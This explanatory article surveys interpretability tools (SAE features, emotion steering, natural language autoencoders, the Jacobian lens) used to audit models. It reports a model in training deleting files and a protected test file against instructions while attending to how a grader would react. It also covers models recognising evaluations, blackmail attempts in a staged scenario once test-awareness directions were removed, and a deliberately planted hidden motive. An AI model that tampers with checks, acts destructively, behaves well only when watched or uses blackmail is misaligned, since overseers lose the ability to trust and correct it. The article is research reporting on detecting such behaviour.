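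Anthropic tested how steering with a large panel of SAE features, emotion directions and personality directions affected destructive actions such as deleting files. The three groups with reliable effects consisted of emotions and personality traits, not SAE features. Steering toward peaceful or relaxed emotions made the model deliberate less and act destructively more often. Steering toward frustration, paranoia, caution or perfectionism had the opposite effect. The researchers derived these directions by contrasting activations on different texts, much like the difference-in-means method that outperformed SAEs in AxBench.

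Anthropic also got no clear answer from SAE features when it tried to explain why some kinds of misconduct had become more common during training. In some cases, searching the training data for telltale phrases and commands helped more. The researchers ran these experiments on earlier versions of Mythos Preview, and they believe such actions are less frequent and less severe in the final version.

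### Natural language autoencoders

In another training session, Mythos Preview deleted a test file although its instructions prohibited modifying such files. On roughly 10% of the tokens, an activation verbalizer, which describes activations in words, produced text about how a grader would react. The researchers found no SAE feature for this and suspect their dictionary was too small to have learned one. The same weakness left many London boroughs without a feature in 2024, but here the missing feature matters for safety.

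Anthropic presented the natural language autoencoder (NLA) in May 2026. Like an SAE, an NLA turns an activation into a readable form and then tries to rebuild the activation from it, but an NLA's readable form is a passage of text. One copy of the model, the verbalizer, writes a description of the activation. A second copy, the reconstructor, receives only that description and tries to produce the original activation. Training rewards the pair for a close match (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*). Nobody has to label features afterward, and a sentence can express how concepts relate, which a list of active features can't.

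Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that descriptions from natural language autoencoders (NLAs) indicated Claude thought it was being tested on 26% of the problems in a popular coding set, compared with under 1% of real conversations. Anthropic also had automated auditors look for a hidden motive it had trained into a small model. Auditors with NLAs found the motive 12% to 15% of the time without seeing the training data responsible, while auditors with other interpretability tools found it less than 3% of the time. The gain is large, but auditors with NLAs still failed in at least 85% of attempts.

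NLAs can mislead because a description can help rebuild an activation without being true. For example, one description quoted a phrase, "Wearing my white jacket", that appeared nowhere in the text. Anyone can catch that mistake by reading the text, but a false statement about the model's reasoning is much harder to detect. Anthropic therefore looks for recurring themes in the descriptions and tries to confirm them by other methods. An NLA also generates hundreds of tokens for every activation it describes, which makes it impractical for the large-scale monitoring of training that Anthropic did with SAE features.

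### The Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which Anthropic introduced in July 2026, is much cheaper. It finds concepts that a model is ready to put into words, whether or not it does so. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, start by measuring how a tiny change to an activation h at layer ℓ and position t alters the model's final layer, at that position and all later ones. The table of these effects is called a Jacobian. They average it over positions and 1,000 texts, to separate what a concept generally leads the model to say from what it does in one particular context:

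J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t, for t′ ≥ t

To read an activation, they multiply it by J_ℓ and then apply the model's last step, which converts its final state into a score for every token. They take the highest-scoring tokens as the reading.

In one example from Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), Claude has to complete a sentence about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The word "spider" appears in the reading, though it is in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the "spider" direction with the one for "ant", Claude answered 6 instead of 8.

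The J-lens can correct the labels of SAE features. Gurnee and colleagues describe a feature that was most active on technical and scientific prose, so a researcher would probably have labeled it "technical exposition". The J-lens reading of its direction was "fake", "fraud" and "suspicious", which suggests that the feature responds to material that seems fabricated. Steering supported the new label. In a staged scenario that gives the model an opportunity for blackmail, the model remarked that it was being tested in 28 of 50 runs, but in only 10 of 50 when the feature was suppressed.

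The researchers also used the lens directly on the same scenario. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did not attempt blackmail in any of 180 runs. They then removed the directions for words such as "fake", "fictional" and "simulation". The model called the scenario a test in 3% of runs, down from 71%, and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180. In most runs it still declined on ethical grounds. The experiment suggests that some of the model's good behavior was due to its awareness of the test.

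Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's language model interpretability team, is less sure about that experiment. In his part of *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues), he points out that removing those directions may simply stop the model from writing the words, and that what it writes affects what it does next. He still expects some real effect. His team reproduced several of the main findings on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model, but not those on poetry and arithmetic, possibly because the team made errors or the model is less capable.

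The lens reads out single tokens, so "prompt injection", an attack hidden in text that a model reads, appears as two separate words. The researchers cannot make sense of some readings. The lens might also miss a harmful habit that training has made automatic, and Gurnee and colleagues do not claim that it is sufficient for monitoring.

Automated investigators with different tools also assessed 18 claims about what Claude was representing in six transcripts. The J-lens did modestly better than an SAE on four claims and worse on one. It roughly matched NLAs on four of the six transcripts, though the comparison favored NLAs because the correct answers came from earlier NLA research.

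Anthropic continues to work on SAEs as well, and its June 2026 *Circuits Updates* includes early research on a new "turn-averaged" version. Nanda considers SAEs and the J-lens about equally useful, but expects SAEs to capture more of the important concepts and many more unimportant ones. He would use the J-lens early in an investigation to suggest explanations for a model's behavior, but would want other evidence before believing them.
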